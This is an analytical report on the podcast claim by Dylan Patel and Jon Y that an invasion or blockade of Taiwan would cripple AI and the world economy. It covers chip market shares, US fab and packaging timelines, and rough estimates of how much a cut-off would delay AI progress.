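# The claim that an invasion or blockade of Taiwan would cripple AI and the world economy

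## What Dylan Patel and Jon Y said

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people off the coast of China. The Chinese government regards it as Chinese territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced computer chips, including most of the processors that train and run AI models. They also make a large share of the cheaper chips used in cars and household goods. People who study AI, trade or defence have therefore asked for years what would happen if a war cut off the supply.

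On 2 October 2024, Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with Dylan Patel and Jon Y on the Dwarkesh Podcast, listed in podcast directories as *Dylan Patel & Jon (Asianometry)*. The episode runs for about two hours and ten minutes and mostly covers Chinese chipmaking, export controls, processor design and the financing of data centres. In the published transcript, *@Asianometry & Dylan Patel*, the Taiwan exchange starts at 00:45:53 and ends by 00:49:21. People often cite this exchange to support the view that losing Taiwan would cripple AI and the world economy. The episode's YouTube version has about 351,000 views.

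### The two guests

Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks how many chips each company makes, who buys them and where data centres are going up. He started as a hobbyist on internet forums, began consulting in earnest in 2020, and employed 14 people by the time of the episode. His customers include chip companies, investors and nearly all the largest cloud providers. Jon Y runs Asianometry, a YouTube channel on semiconductors and Asian business history that began as travel videos for his mother. He lives in Taiwan and doesn't show his face or give his full surname on the channel.

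The Chip Letter's *Dylan and Jon on the Dwarkesh Podcast* ranked Dylan Patel and Jon Y among the world's best commentators on semiconductors, though its writer also thanked both for their early support. They are well placed to say what Taiwan makes and who needs it, but neither is an economist or a military analyst. Jon Y told the podcast's host that he feels like a fraud when he hears Patel recite production figures. AI is also not Jon Y's main interest. The host of another podcast, Hear This Idea, remarked in *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Problems And Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that Jon Y had thought much less explicitly than other recent guests about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

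### Fabs, foundries and nodes

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which machines build billions of tiny switches and the wiring between them. The factory that does this is called a fab. Many of the best-known chip companies, including Nvidia and Apple, design chips but own no fabs. They pay a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs, to make their chips. The largest foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC.

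After the fab makes a chip, a packaging plant turns the bare piece of silicon into a part that can go on a circuit board. AI accelerators, the chips for training and running AI models, need advanced packaging, a harder version of this step that joins processor and memory chips into one unit. Patel recalled in the episode that people in the industry pointed to CoWoS, TSMC's main advanced packaging method, as the bottleneck in 2023.

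A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology. Nodes are named by a length in nanometres, and newer nodes have smaller numbers. Leading-edge chips are logic chips made on the newest nodes, and they go into accelerators, phones and PCs. In October 2024 the newest node in volume production was 3 nm, and 2 nm has since followed. Mature chips, which the podcast calls trailing-edge, are made on older nodes, usually 28 nm and above. They handle switching, sensing and regulation in cars, appliances and displays.

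Engineers develop each node's recipe through years of experiments on temperature, pressure and chemistry, and the companies keep it secret. Small errors compound. Jon Y gave the example of a thousand-step process in which each step succeeds 98 or 99% of the time and 40% of the chips come out working. Those figures are inconsistent, because at 99% a step almost no chips would survive a thousand steps, and a 40% yield requires about 99.9% at each. The error doesn't affect his point, but it is typical of how both men handled numbers that day, quickly and from memory.

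The episode also covered why so much of this ended up in Taiwan. Jon Y said that after TSMC invented the foundry business, imitators appeared in Malaysia, Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan. Each new node then cost more than the last, so a foundry needed orders from more customers to pay for it, and the number of competitors fell. He thought that 2 nm made economic sense only because about five very large players were spending on it. The older nodes stayed in Taiwan because TSMC keeps building new fabs for new designs and uses the fabs they leave behind for older products. Chip Chatter's *My takes on Dwarkesh's chip questions*, a newsletter writer's answers to the host's questions, adds that TSMC has already paid for the machines in those fabs and that the machines last a long time, so the company has good reason to keep them running.

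### The question

The host said, "Suppose Taiwan is invaded or Taiwan has an earthquake." He then added the condition that everything else depends on, that "nothing is shipped out of Taiwan from now on." He asked how the rest of the world would feel it after a day, a week, a month and a year.

So the two guests could assume the total and permanent loss of Taiwan's fabs and exports, without having to argue that an attack would cause it or estimate partial damage. That makes their answer close to a worst case for chips. It understates the worst case for a war, because the question covers only Taiwan's exports and a war would also disrupt trade with China.

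Nobody in the exchange mentioned a blockade, in which China would cut off the island's sea and air traffic by force without landing troops. A complete blockade would meet the host's condition while it lasted, but the fabs might survive and exports could then resume, which the words "from now on" rule out. After an earthquake, unlike an invasion, the rest of the world could send engineers and spare parts. Patel evidently had the invasion in mind, because a couple of weeks into his timeline he said a war was probably under way.

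### The answer

Jon Y spoke first, and reluctantly, asking whether he could just say that it was all terrible. His one analytical point was that people would focus on leading-edge chips and forget the trailing-edge ones they depend on every day. Everybody worries about AI, he said, but "you're not going to get your fridge", or your car. Chip Chatter considered this point about older nodes the key to the discussion, arguing that almost anything a person touches, apart from a phone or a laptop, runs on chips probably made above 28 nm.

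Patel then said the stock market would crash on day one because the six or seven largest American technology companies make up 60 to 75% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and their whole business relies on chips. (That percentage is far too high.) Within a couple of weeks, there would be a rush to build fabs elsewhere, environmental rules would be abandoned, and companies would be trying to work out how to repair their supply chains. At six months, the chips for new cars would have run out or gone to military production. "You can no longer make cars," he said. He did not explain the six-month delay, which presumably reflects chips already in warehouses and in transit.

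Much of the answer was about cars. Patel said that a new car has more than 2,000 chips, even if it has a combustion engine, and that a single Tesla door handle has about four. Jon Y added that cars are now "like 40% chips", without saying 40% of what. Most of the chips in a car are microcontrollers, which are small, cheap processors that each run one function. Patel argued that carmakers no longer know how to build a car without them.

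He conceded that production would not stop altogether, since there are fabs in Europe, the United States, Japan and Singapore. But he worried about the concentration in Taiwan, which he said had grown with every node. He then gave his most quoted figures. At 28 nm, he said, Taiwan has 80% of the world's production. At 130 nm, an older node still, he mentioned chips from Texas Instruments, Analog Devices and NXP, and said that Taiwanese foundries make "100% of it". These claims are inconsistent. A share that falls from 100% at 130 nm to 80% at 28 nm has not grown with every node, and a 100% share would mean that the fabs he had just listed make none of these chips. He may have meant only the chips that the three companies outsource to foundries. He gave no source for the 80%, which would need to be checked separately against industry data.

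The best argument in the passage is that one missing part can stop a whole product from being made, and it does not depend on exact shares. A display needs a driver chip, which Patel placed on the 28 nm node. "Even if I could make my Mac chip," he said, he could not make the chip that drives the display. A laptop maker without that chip cannot finish its laptops, however many processors it has. The loss of a part that costs very little can therefore hold up a product worth thousands of times more, and a modest shortfall in chips might produce a large one in finished goods. Patel did not mention that this also gives manufacturers a strong motive to redesign, substitute and pay almost any price for the missing part.

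He closed with a list of things that would disappear, from fridges and cars to weed whackers, and with the line people remember, "We'd have a tech reset." He never defined the phrase. He had used it earlier about the market crash, where it seems to mean a collapse in the value of technology companies. At the end it seems to mean that people would have to live without a lot of modern equipment. The host had asked about effects up to a year out, but Patel's timeline stopped at six months. Neither guest estimated the loss to world output or how many years recovery would take.

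### What they said about AI

Neither man said that AI progress would halt, though summaries of the exchange often include that claim. AI comes up twice in the passage, both times briefly. Jon Y mentions it as the thing everyone worries about, in order to turn the conversation to fridges. Patel mentions it to explain the crash, saying that Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and Meta all rely on it entirely. He does not discuss how many accelerators would still reach the market, or whether existing data centres would keep running.

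The claim does not appear in the rest of the episode either. The nearest thing to it is a remark by Jon Y more than an hour after the Taiwan question: "You could freeze AI for another two decades." He was talking about the effects of an investment bubble. In the 1990s, he said, investors put immense sums into optical technology and microscopic machines because they expected the boom in fibre-optic networks to continue. The boom ended around 2002 or 2003, and in his view those fields have not recovered since. The same might happen to AI if it disappointed investors, even without any disruption to Taiwan's fabs. Patel agreed that it was possible.

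Still, a listener could put the popular version together from other parts of the conversation. "AI really, really wants new process nodes," Patel said earlier. A data centre has limited electricity, and newer chips do more calculation with it. He said that moving from 5 nm to 3 nm saves about 20% of the power per transistor, and that the gain for a whole chip is larger because denser chips keep more data on board and spend less energy moving it. He could see AI taking 60 to 80% of TSMC's newest capacity by 2028. He also expected the largest group of connected AI processors to grow from 100,000 in 2024 to between 300,000 and 500,000 in 2025. It is hard to see who would make the chips for this growth without TSMC.

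However, he also thought better chip design could bring hundredfold gains even if the industry stopped shrinking transistors altogether. Progress in AI hardware would then not depend entirely on new nodes, although someone would still have to manufacture the better designs. Patel did address AI directly in March 2026, when the host of the same podcast asked him about a blockade. He replied that the ability to add computing power "goes to almost zero". That claim is about new chips and doesn't imply that existing ones would stop running.

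### The claim as a chain

The argument people take from the exchange has three parts. If nothing leaves Taiwan, the world loses a large part of its supply of new chips and cannot quickly replace it. AI companies can then add little computing power, so AI slows down. The world economy also shrinks because it lacks chips for its products.

The economic damage would not have to result from harm to AI. Apart from the stock market crash, Patel's argument for it is about losing the supply of microcontrollers and display drivers. AI companies might get by for years on the accelerators they already have while car plants stood idle, or manufacturers might find enough mature chips elsewhere while AI companies ran short of accelerators. Evidence about one kind of harm is therefore little help in judging the other.

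The argument also describes only what would follow if Taiwan's exports stopped, and neither guest put a probability on that. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that US officials now think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely. They regard 2027 as the year by which China's forces should be ready, and think the risk will rise after Taiwan's 2028 election if the ruling party wins again. But Howard Altman's *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (2026) reports that Admiral Sam Paparo, the top US commander in the Pacific, warned on 5 December 2026 that "their confidence is increasing". There is less evidence about the likelihood of a blockade, because the US intelligence agencies' public assessment considers only an invasion, as the Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, points out.

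## How much chipmaking would be lost, and how fast it could be replaced

### Taiwan's share of advanced chips

Estimates of Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chips include 62%, 90% and 97%. The 62% figure comes from Bloomberg Economics, which published a set of war and blockade scenarios in February 2026. It is Taiwan's share of the world's capacity to make cutting-edge logic chips in 2024, so the total includes everything Samsung's and Intel's fabs could make if they ran full, even when they have few customers.

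*The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation by Mickle, puts Taiwan's share of "high-end" chips at 90%. That is close to a well-known older figure. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's lobby, estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity below 10 nm in 2019 and South Korea had the other 8%. Their 2024 update put Taiwan's share at 69% in 2022. Bloomberg Economics drew on the update, so part of the gap between 90% and 62% is a difference in dates.

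The 97% figure comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who used it at Davos in January 2026, also for "high-end chips". Mickle judged it slightly above industry estimates. It is far too high as a share of capacity, but capacity understates how much buyers depend on Taiwan, because it includes fabs that Samsung and Intel have struggled to fill.

The world depends on Taiwan more for AI accelerators than for advanced chips in general. TSMC makes nearly all the accelerators designed by American companies, mostly in Taiwan. Patel said in March 2026 that Nvidia, with one new model, was almost the only company making AI chips at Samsung. Huawei and other Chinese companies have a separate supply. The processors that TSMC makes in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging, so nearly every accelerator sold outside China passes through the island. Bessent's 97% is probably about right for accelerators,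 though he didn't limit the figure to them.

### Older nodes

Figures for mature chips as a whole put Taiwan's share well below the 80% at 28 nm and 100% around 130 nm that Patel gave on the podcast. Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan at 31% of capacity for less-advanced chips in 2024, and Mickle writes that Taiwan makes a third of the basic chips in cars, tractors, phone masts and pacemakers. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, gave 43% for 2024, but it counted only foundries. This raises Taiwan's share because it excludes companies that manufacture their own designs, few of which are Taiwanese.

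These figures cover many nodes at once, so Taiwan's share at 28 nm alone could be higher. Still, 80% is hard to believe, because Samsung, GlobalFoundries and China's SMIC all make 28 nm chips, and TSMC also makes them in China and Japan. The 100% figure is doubtful too, since Texas Instruments makes most of its chips in its own fabs.

Bloomberg Economics estimates that Taiwan supplies about 18% of the chips used in cars. It adds that chips at 28 nm and above are easier to replace than the newest ones, which cars need for self-driving functions. Losing that 18% could still stop many production lines if it included parts that nobody else makes.

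A war would cut the supply of mature chips far more than a blockade would. China has 32% of the world's mature capacity, and Bloomberg Economics assumes that China would stop exporting chips if it were fighting the US. Together with Taiwan's 31%, the loss would be 63%, about the same as at the leading edge. Fabs in other countries would also run short of Taiwanese materials and packaging. In a blockade, Chinese fabs could keep selling mature chips abroad unless governments on either side banned it.

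### From wafer to server

Making an accelerator takes three main stages: a fab makes the processor, a packaging plant adds the memory, most of which comes from South Korea, and an assembler builds the finished units into servers. Companies can now do the first and last stages in the United States, but the processors go to Taiwan in between for CoWoS packaging. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, that TSMC has begun making the processor for Nvidia's GB300 on a 4 nm node at its Arizona site. The Taiwanese companies Foxconn and Wistron have set up server assembly in Houston and Dallas.

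That was already the route in October 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went to Phoenix to celebrate the company's first American-made AI chip. Mickle points out that the chip wasn't finished. Nine months later, James (2026) found in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* that chips in the Blackwell family, which includes the GB300, were still being packaged offshore.

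Since then companies have signed contracts and begun construction. In June 2026 TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026), under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor (Evertiq, *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US*, 2026). A month later Nvidia agreed to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand in Arizona (Stanciuc, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, 2026).

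None of this will help before 2028. Manufacturing Dive reported that Amkor expected to finish its first Arizona plant in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. Customers have already committed to more than the plant's 33,000 square metres of cleanroom, so in September 2026 Amkor announced a second phase, which it expects to add 60,000 by the end of 2029. TSMC has broken ground on its own packaging plant in Phoenix, and senior executive Kevin Zhang gave "before 2029" as the target for CoWoS there, according to *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*. If Taiwan's exports stopped in 2027, Arizona would be making processors with nowhere to send them for packaging.

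Nvidia would presumably look for other packagers. Intel offers advanced packaging, but customers would have to adapt and retest products designed for CoWoS. Other companies may also be unable to make packages as large as TSMC's. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October 2026 that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once, and that he believed no other company could. Wei has an interest in saying so, but Nvidia's willingness to fly chips across the Pacific suggests that it has found nothing as good closer to home.

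### Fabs outside Taiwan

TSMC's first Arizona fab has been in commercial production since the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that it is now increasing its output and contributing to profits. The second fab, for 3 nm chips, should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. Wei said on the October call that its building is complete and crews are installing machines, according to the transcript published by 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*, which is also the source for the production date. TSMC plans to make 2 nm chips at the third fab, according to *Is TSMC poised for more expansion in Phoenix amid AI boom?*, and machines are due to start arriving there in September 2027, according to Chen. In July 2026 TSMC announced several more American fabs for 2 nm and below, which brings its planned US spending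 to $265 billion, according to Saleem.

For now, TSMC's American fabs make nothing more advanced than 4 nm chips, while its Taiwanese fabs make 3 nm and 2 nm chips in volume. The lag is partly deliberate. Mickle reports that an unofficial Taiwanese government rule requires TSMC to introduce its best technology on the island first. The lag matters for AI because the newest accelerators are moving to 3 nm, which TSMC can't make in Arizona until its second fab there opens. Its second fab in Japan should start making 3 nm chips in 2028.

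Samsung and Intel are the other companies that could make accelerators. Samsung pledged $45 billion for two factories in Taylor, Texas, but had no customer there until it signed a deal with Tesla in July 2025. Three people familiar with the deal told Mickle that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, pursued it because he was worried about an attack on Taiwan. Samsung's larger fabs are in South Korea, where a regional war would disrupt shipping.

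Intel was in such difficulty by 2025 that the US government took a 10% stake in it. Nvidia then invested $5 billion and agreed to work with Intel on AI chips, and Apple began evaluating Intel's manufacturing. But neither Intel nor Samsung could immediately take over TSMC's orders, because each foundry has its own manufacturing process and a customer has to rework its design before switching. Patel noted in another context that chip design alone takes more than a year.

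### Why so little has moved

American officials have been trying to reduce this dependence since at least 2021. Joe Biden's administration offered about $50 billion in subsidies, and Donald Trump's threatened tariffs. Companies are on course to spend $200 billion on American chip plants by 2030, enough to raise the country's capacity by half. Even so, Mickle reports that the US would have only about 10% of world production in 2030, much the same as in 2020, because Taiwan, China and others are building quickly too. That forecast covers all chips, whereas the Biden administration hoped for about 20% of world capacity in advanced chips by 2030. The forecast came before TSMC's July announcement, but few of the fabs in that plan are likely to be running by 2030.

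Cost is one reason for the slow progress. Industry executives told Mickle that chips made in the US cost over 25% more, because of materials, labour and permits. TSMC expects its foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin by about 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 in later years, which it can afford because that margin is around 66%.

A larger obstacle was the lack of orders. TSMC wouldn't build more fabs in Arizona without them, and its customers were reluctant to pay extra for chips a generation behind Taiwan's. No company stood to gain much by moving first, either. Bill Wiseman of the consulting firm McKinsey summed up the executives' thinking as "If we're screwed, everyone else is screwed". Orders picked up only after Trump threatened tariffs and demand for AI chips outran supply. TSMC is still expanding mainly in Taiwan, where it plans 13 new plants for advanced chips and packaging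 over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad.

If Taiwan's exports stopped, buyers would take chips from anywhere at almost any price, so cost and lack of customers would cease to matter almost at once. New fabs would still take time to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and needed more than four years to reach commercial production there. It committed to the second in 2022 and expects production in 2027. TSMC can build faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced an extra 3 nm fab in Tainan that should start production in the first half of 2028, between one and two years later. A crash programme abroad might approach that speed with permits waived and unlimited money, but it would lack the Taiwanese suppliers and construction crews that make that pace possible.

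Chip inventories wouldn't last nearly that long. Bloomberg Economics expects them to run out within weeks. In a confidential 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, which Mickle saw, McKinsey was more hopeful and thought that many of the largest US technology companies could operate for several months.

One new fab would replace only a small part of Taiwan's capacity. How fast the rest could be replaced depends on how many machines are available. Patel expects ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, to be the main limit on AI computing by 2030, and TSMC already describes equipment as scarce. After a cut-off, toolmakers could help by sending machines meant for Taiwan's 13 new plants to other countries. But the thousands of machines already in Taiwanese fabs took decades to accumulate, so replacing most of the lost leading-edge capacity would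 probably take five years or more.

### How fabs stop and restart

All of this assumes that Taiwan's fabs are permanently lost. A blockade might leave them undamaged but unable to run, because they depend on imported gases, chemicals, spare parts and fuel. Taiwan generates more than 40% of its electricity from imported natural gas and keeps less than two weeks' supply in storage. The government could give fabs priority over other users, but not for long. Bloomberg Economics also describes a milder blockade, in which China inspects ships and stops only some of them. The fabs might be able to keep running under those conditions.

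Earthquakes give the best evidence on how quickly fabs can restart. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, TSMC said more than 70% of its machines were working again within ten hours. In 1999 a stronger earthquake cut the power to Hsinchu, where much of the industry is, and recovery took weeks. In both cases the buildings survived and electricity came back fairly soon. A fab under blockade might not get power and supplies until the blockade ended.

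Restarting an idle fab would be slow, and Bloomberg Economics says it could take months for exports to resume. Much of the delay comes from the manufacturing process itself. A leading-edge wafer spends around three months in the fab, and an uncontrolled shutdown can ruin those already in progress, so a fab that restarts empty has nothing to ship for about three months. Packaging adds some weeks, and engineers also have to clean and recalibrate the machines. The world might therefore lose about six months of Taiwanese chips in a two-month blockade, which is much less than a permanent loss of supply.

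A war could do lasting damage even if neither side targeted the fabs. Many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its industrial areas, and Mickle notes that Hsinchu lies beside the beaches best suited to a landing. Bloomberg Economics also expects cyberattacks and cut undersea cables, which could deprive fabs of power and water, and thinks engineers might not come to work. Bloomberg News reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could deliberately shut down the most advanced lithography machines remotely if China invaded. TSMC's large fabs in the south, in Tainan and Kaohsiung, might escape damage. But any fab under Chinese control would probably lose its foreign suppliers of parts and software, and might then be of little use.

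### Evacuating the engineers

If fabs take years to build and only a few thousand people know how to run them, one option is to evacuate those people. In March 2026, the podcast's host asked Patel how much a plan to fly every TSMC process engineer out during a blockade would reduce the risk. The host thought moving the machines was impractical because a single advanced lithography tool fills several aircraft.

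Patel replied that evacuation wouldn't solve the problem. Chipmaking machines contain many chips from Taiwan, he said, so the world would need Taiwanese chips to build the machines for replacement fabs. The engineers would bring their know-how, but would have to reproduce in Arizona what TSMC had built up over many years. Patel added that if Taiwan's fabs were destroyed, China would have a more complete chip industry of its own than the rest of the world.

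His point about the machines is weaker than it sounds, and he partly conceded this when he said that toolmakers have some other suppliers and don't use very advanced chips in lithography machines. Around two-thirds of the world's capacity for mature chips is outside Taiwan. Toolmakers build machines in small numbers and need few chips compared with carmakers, so governments could easily give them priority. Some machines would need redesigned circuit boards, and testing those might take months, which would delay the rebuilding but not prevent it.

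A more serious problem is that the engineers would have too few fabs to work in. If they reached Phoenix at the end of 2027 and TSMC had kept to its schedule, they would find two working fabs, a third still receiving its machines and no CoWoS line. Evacuating them too early could also do harm, because intact fabs need the same engineers, and flying them out would shut down production that might otherwise resume when the blockade ended. Waiting until the fabs were lost would mean getting thousands of people, and presumably their families, past Chinese aircraft during a war.

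## What would happen to AI

### Existing chips and new ones

If Taiwan's exports stopped, data centres would keep running on the accelerators they already had, but companies would lose most of the new ones they put into service each year. The harm to AI therefore depends on how heavily future progress relies on new accelerators.

The AI industry measures computing capacity by the electricity it draws. In March 2026, Patel expected the industry to be adding hundreds of gigawatts a year by the end of the decade. He thought that without Taiwan, Intel and Samsung together might supply 10 gigawatts a year, or perhaps 20, which he called "nothing". The existing capacity would remain, but he said it "pales in comparison to the capacity that's being expanded".

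The 10 or 20 gigawatts the world would add in Patel's scenario is small compared with that forecast, but it is at least half of the roughly 20 gigawatts he said in the same interview that the United States would add in 2026. The early years would be worse, because Intel and Samsung couldn't take over TSMC's designs immediately and there would be nowhere to package the processors made in Arizona.

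The best figures for installed compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales from company accounts and press reports. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, which are each chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and that the stock tripled that year. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses.

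The stock has grown a lot since. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total compute rose 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Liang's figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) imply about 44 million in July, which is probably too high because they include sites still under construction. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million in 2026, more than all chip companies together had sold by the end of 2025.

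Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, all the compute installed before a given year equals about two-thirds of that year's additions. Losing one year of new chips would mean losing about 1.5 times as much compute as the world already had, and losing three years of them would mean losing nearly 15 times as much. The phrase "pales in comparison" therefore fits a long cut-off much better than a short one.

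All this assumes the boom would otherwise have continued, which Epoch AI doubts. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leading AI companies use most of the world's compute, that spending would have to more than double every year for them to keep growing at their recent pace. If growth was going to slow anyway, a cut-off would set AI back less than the trend suggests.

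Data centres would go on switching on new accelerators for three to six months after the last shipment, because installation takes that long. Given this delay, Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running at that point.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 100 units of compute, 50 of them added in the past year, and that the total doubles every year. In two years it would reach 400. If a cut-off reduced additions to 5 units a year, it would reach 110.

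If better software also triples what each chip can do every year, each chip will do nine times as much after two years. What researchers call effective compute, the chip fleet multiplied by this software gain, would then grow 36-fold in two years without a cut-off and about tenfold with one. Tenfold growth would take about 15 months without a cut-off, so after two years AI would be about nine months behind where it would otherwise have been.

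The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of software improvement. The table shows the result two years after the cut-off for three rates, each compared with normal growth with software tripling.

| Software efficiency after the cut-off | Growth in effective compute | Time normal growth would need | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 9.9-fold | 15 months | 9 months |
| Doubles every year | 4.4-fold | 10 months | 14 months |
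| Stops improving | 1.1-fold | Under 1 month | 23 months |

### Could better software replace the missing chips?

The example suggests that AI progress would slow down but not stop, which is an objection to the popular claim. There is good evidence for this. The EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a secondary compilation, cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14. Doubling every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain per year, close to the tripling in the example, while doubling every 14 months is only a 1.8-fold gain.

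Old chips also become more useful as models improve. Patel pointed out that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model current in March 2026, was much better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so an H100 could produce more text with it. He argued that an H100 was worth more in 2026 than three years before. An H100 cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run, but some AI companies were renting them for two to three years at $2.40 an hour. The rent had been about $2 in 2024, and it rose even though Nvidia was by then selling far better chips. In a cut-off, companies would have even more reason to keep old chips in service.

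The leading AI companies could also keep growing for a while by taking compute from everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers used less than half. The rest served smaller AI companies, recommendation systems, image generators and other uses. Anthropic has already agreed to rent a whole data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its rival xAI. But if both OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their compute every year, as OpenAI has been doing, while the world's total stayed the same, they would be using nearly all of it in little more than a year.

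AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so efficiency could keep improving even with fewer new chips. Bogaart and colleagues mention this when discussing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored above trend on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in November 2026, but they caution that it is one data point. AI systems that do research also need accelerators, so they would compete with all other users for the same chips.

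The main weakness of this objection is that finding efficiency gains takes compute. Researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work, and Patel says the gains are so large that AI companies want to use most of their compute for research rather than for building the next model. The rates were also measured in years when researchers had several times more compute each year than the year before. With a fixed fleet, they could run fewer experiments than planned and couldn't test ideas at scales beyond the existing data centres. Efficiency would probably keep improving, but more slowly than it has recently, which makes the middle row of the table more plausible than the top one.

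Customers would compete with researchers for the chips. Patel calculated in March that if Anthropic's revenue kept rising by $6 billion a month, it would need about 4 more gigawatts within ten months to serve customers, with nothing extra for research. Sevilla estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of an accelerator had already risen by about 30% in 2026. After a cut-off, an AI company would have to charge much more, turn customers away or give up research.

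Raw compute figures also understate what these customers would lose. Li found that capacity for running AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are especially good at running agents, and an invasion or blockade would cut off the supply of those chips.

Accelerators also fail. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* makes no explicit deduction for retired chips, because the fleet has grown so fast that retirements hardly affect the total. They would matter once growth stopped. In the worked example, a failure rate of 5% a year would cancel out the five units added. Epoch AI says AI hardware generally lasts several years, though people dispute the exact figure. Since most of the fleet is under two years old, few chips would wear out in a short cut-off, but many would in one lasting five years or more.

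### How long a delay?

Published estimates are few and measure different things. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, lists ten conditions for AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. One is that war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, doesn't derail progress, which they considered 70% likely. The remaining 30% is the chance that war would cause AI to miss the 2043 deadline, and it doesn't measure how long the delay would last. The paper also predates most of today's installed compute.

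A more recent forum post, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, argues that many AI forecasts leave out the possibility of a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI. It cites a figure of 20 months for other companies to catch up with TSMC, and a forecast that world production of microprocessors would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". The post gives no estimate of its own and calls for someone to model the question properly.

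The delay would likely fall between these two figures. Twenty months might be enough for a competitor to match TSMC's technology, but making chips in TSMC's volumes would take much longer. The 15-year forecast is too pessimistic because much of the world's capacity, especially for mature chips, is outside Taiwan. Fabs elsewhere rely on some Taiwanese materials, but replacing those probably wouldn't take 15 years.

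In the worked example, if replacing the lost capacity took five years and additions stayed at five units a year, AI would end up nearly two years behind if software efficiency tripled every year, and nearly three years behind if it doubled. A two-month blockade that cost the world six months of Taiwanese chips would delay AI by a few months at most. These rough figures treat effective compute as progress, which is a simplification, and leave out a possible collapse in investment, which could do more damage than the chip shortage.

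Epoch AI reached a similar view about a milder case, in which growth in compute slows because companies can no longer afford it. It saw no reason to expect a "wall", because constant spending would still add to the stock of compute, chips would keep improving, and companies could do research and train new models on the compute they had. If the supply of chips were cut off, only the last of these reasons would fully hold.

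### The United States and China

Most of the lost chips would have gone to the United States, so it would lose the most in absolute terms. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. It is harder to say whether China would gain on the United States.

The argument that China would gain starts from the importance of chips to national power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls advanced AI chips the currency of economic power, because AI agents can do the work of skilled people and a country can run only as many agents as its chips allow. The paper urges the United States to make its own chips to avoid the risk in Taiwan. Patel argued that a cut-off would leave China with the more complete chip industry. If so, the West would lose its source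 of power while China kept its own.

China may be preparing to end its reliance on Taiwanese chip manufacturing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Chinese regulators are considering barring Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries, including TSMC. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* argues that the United States would be much more vulnerable to a disruption if China ended its reliance well before America did.

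But China's own production is still very small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million in 2026. Most are weak, so they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, under 4% of Nvidia's output. About a third of them depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Even Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) calls TSMC's role in supplying China a massive failure of American export controls.

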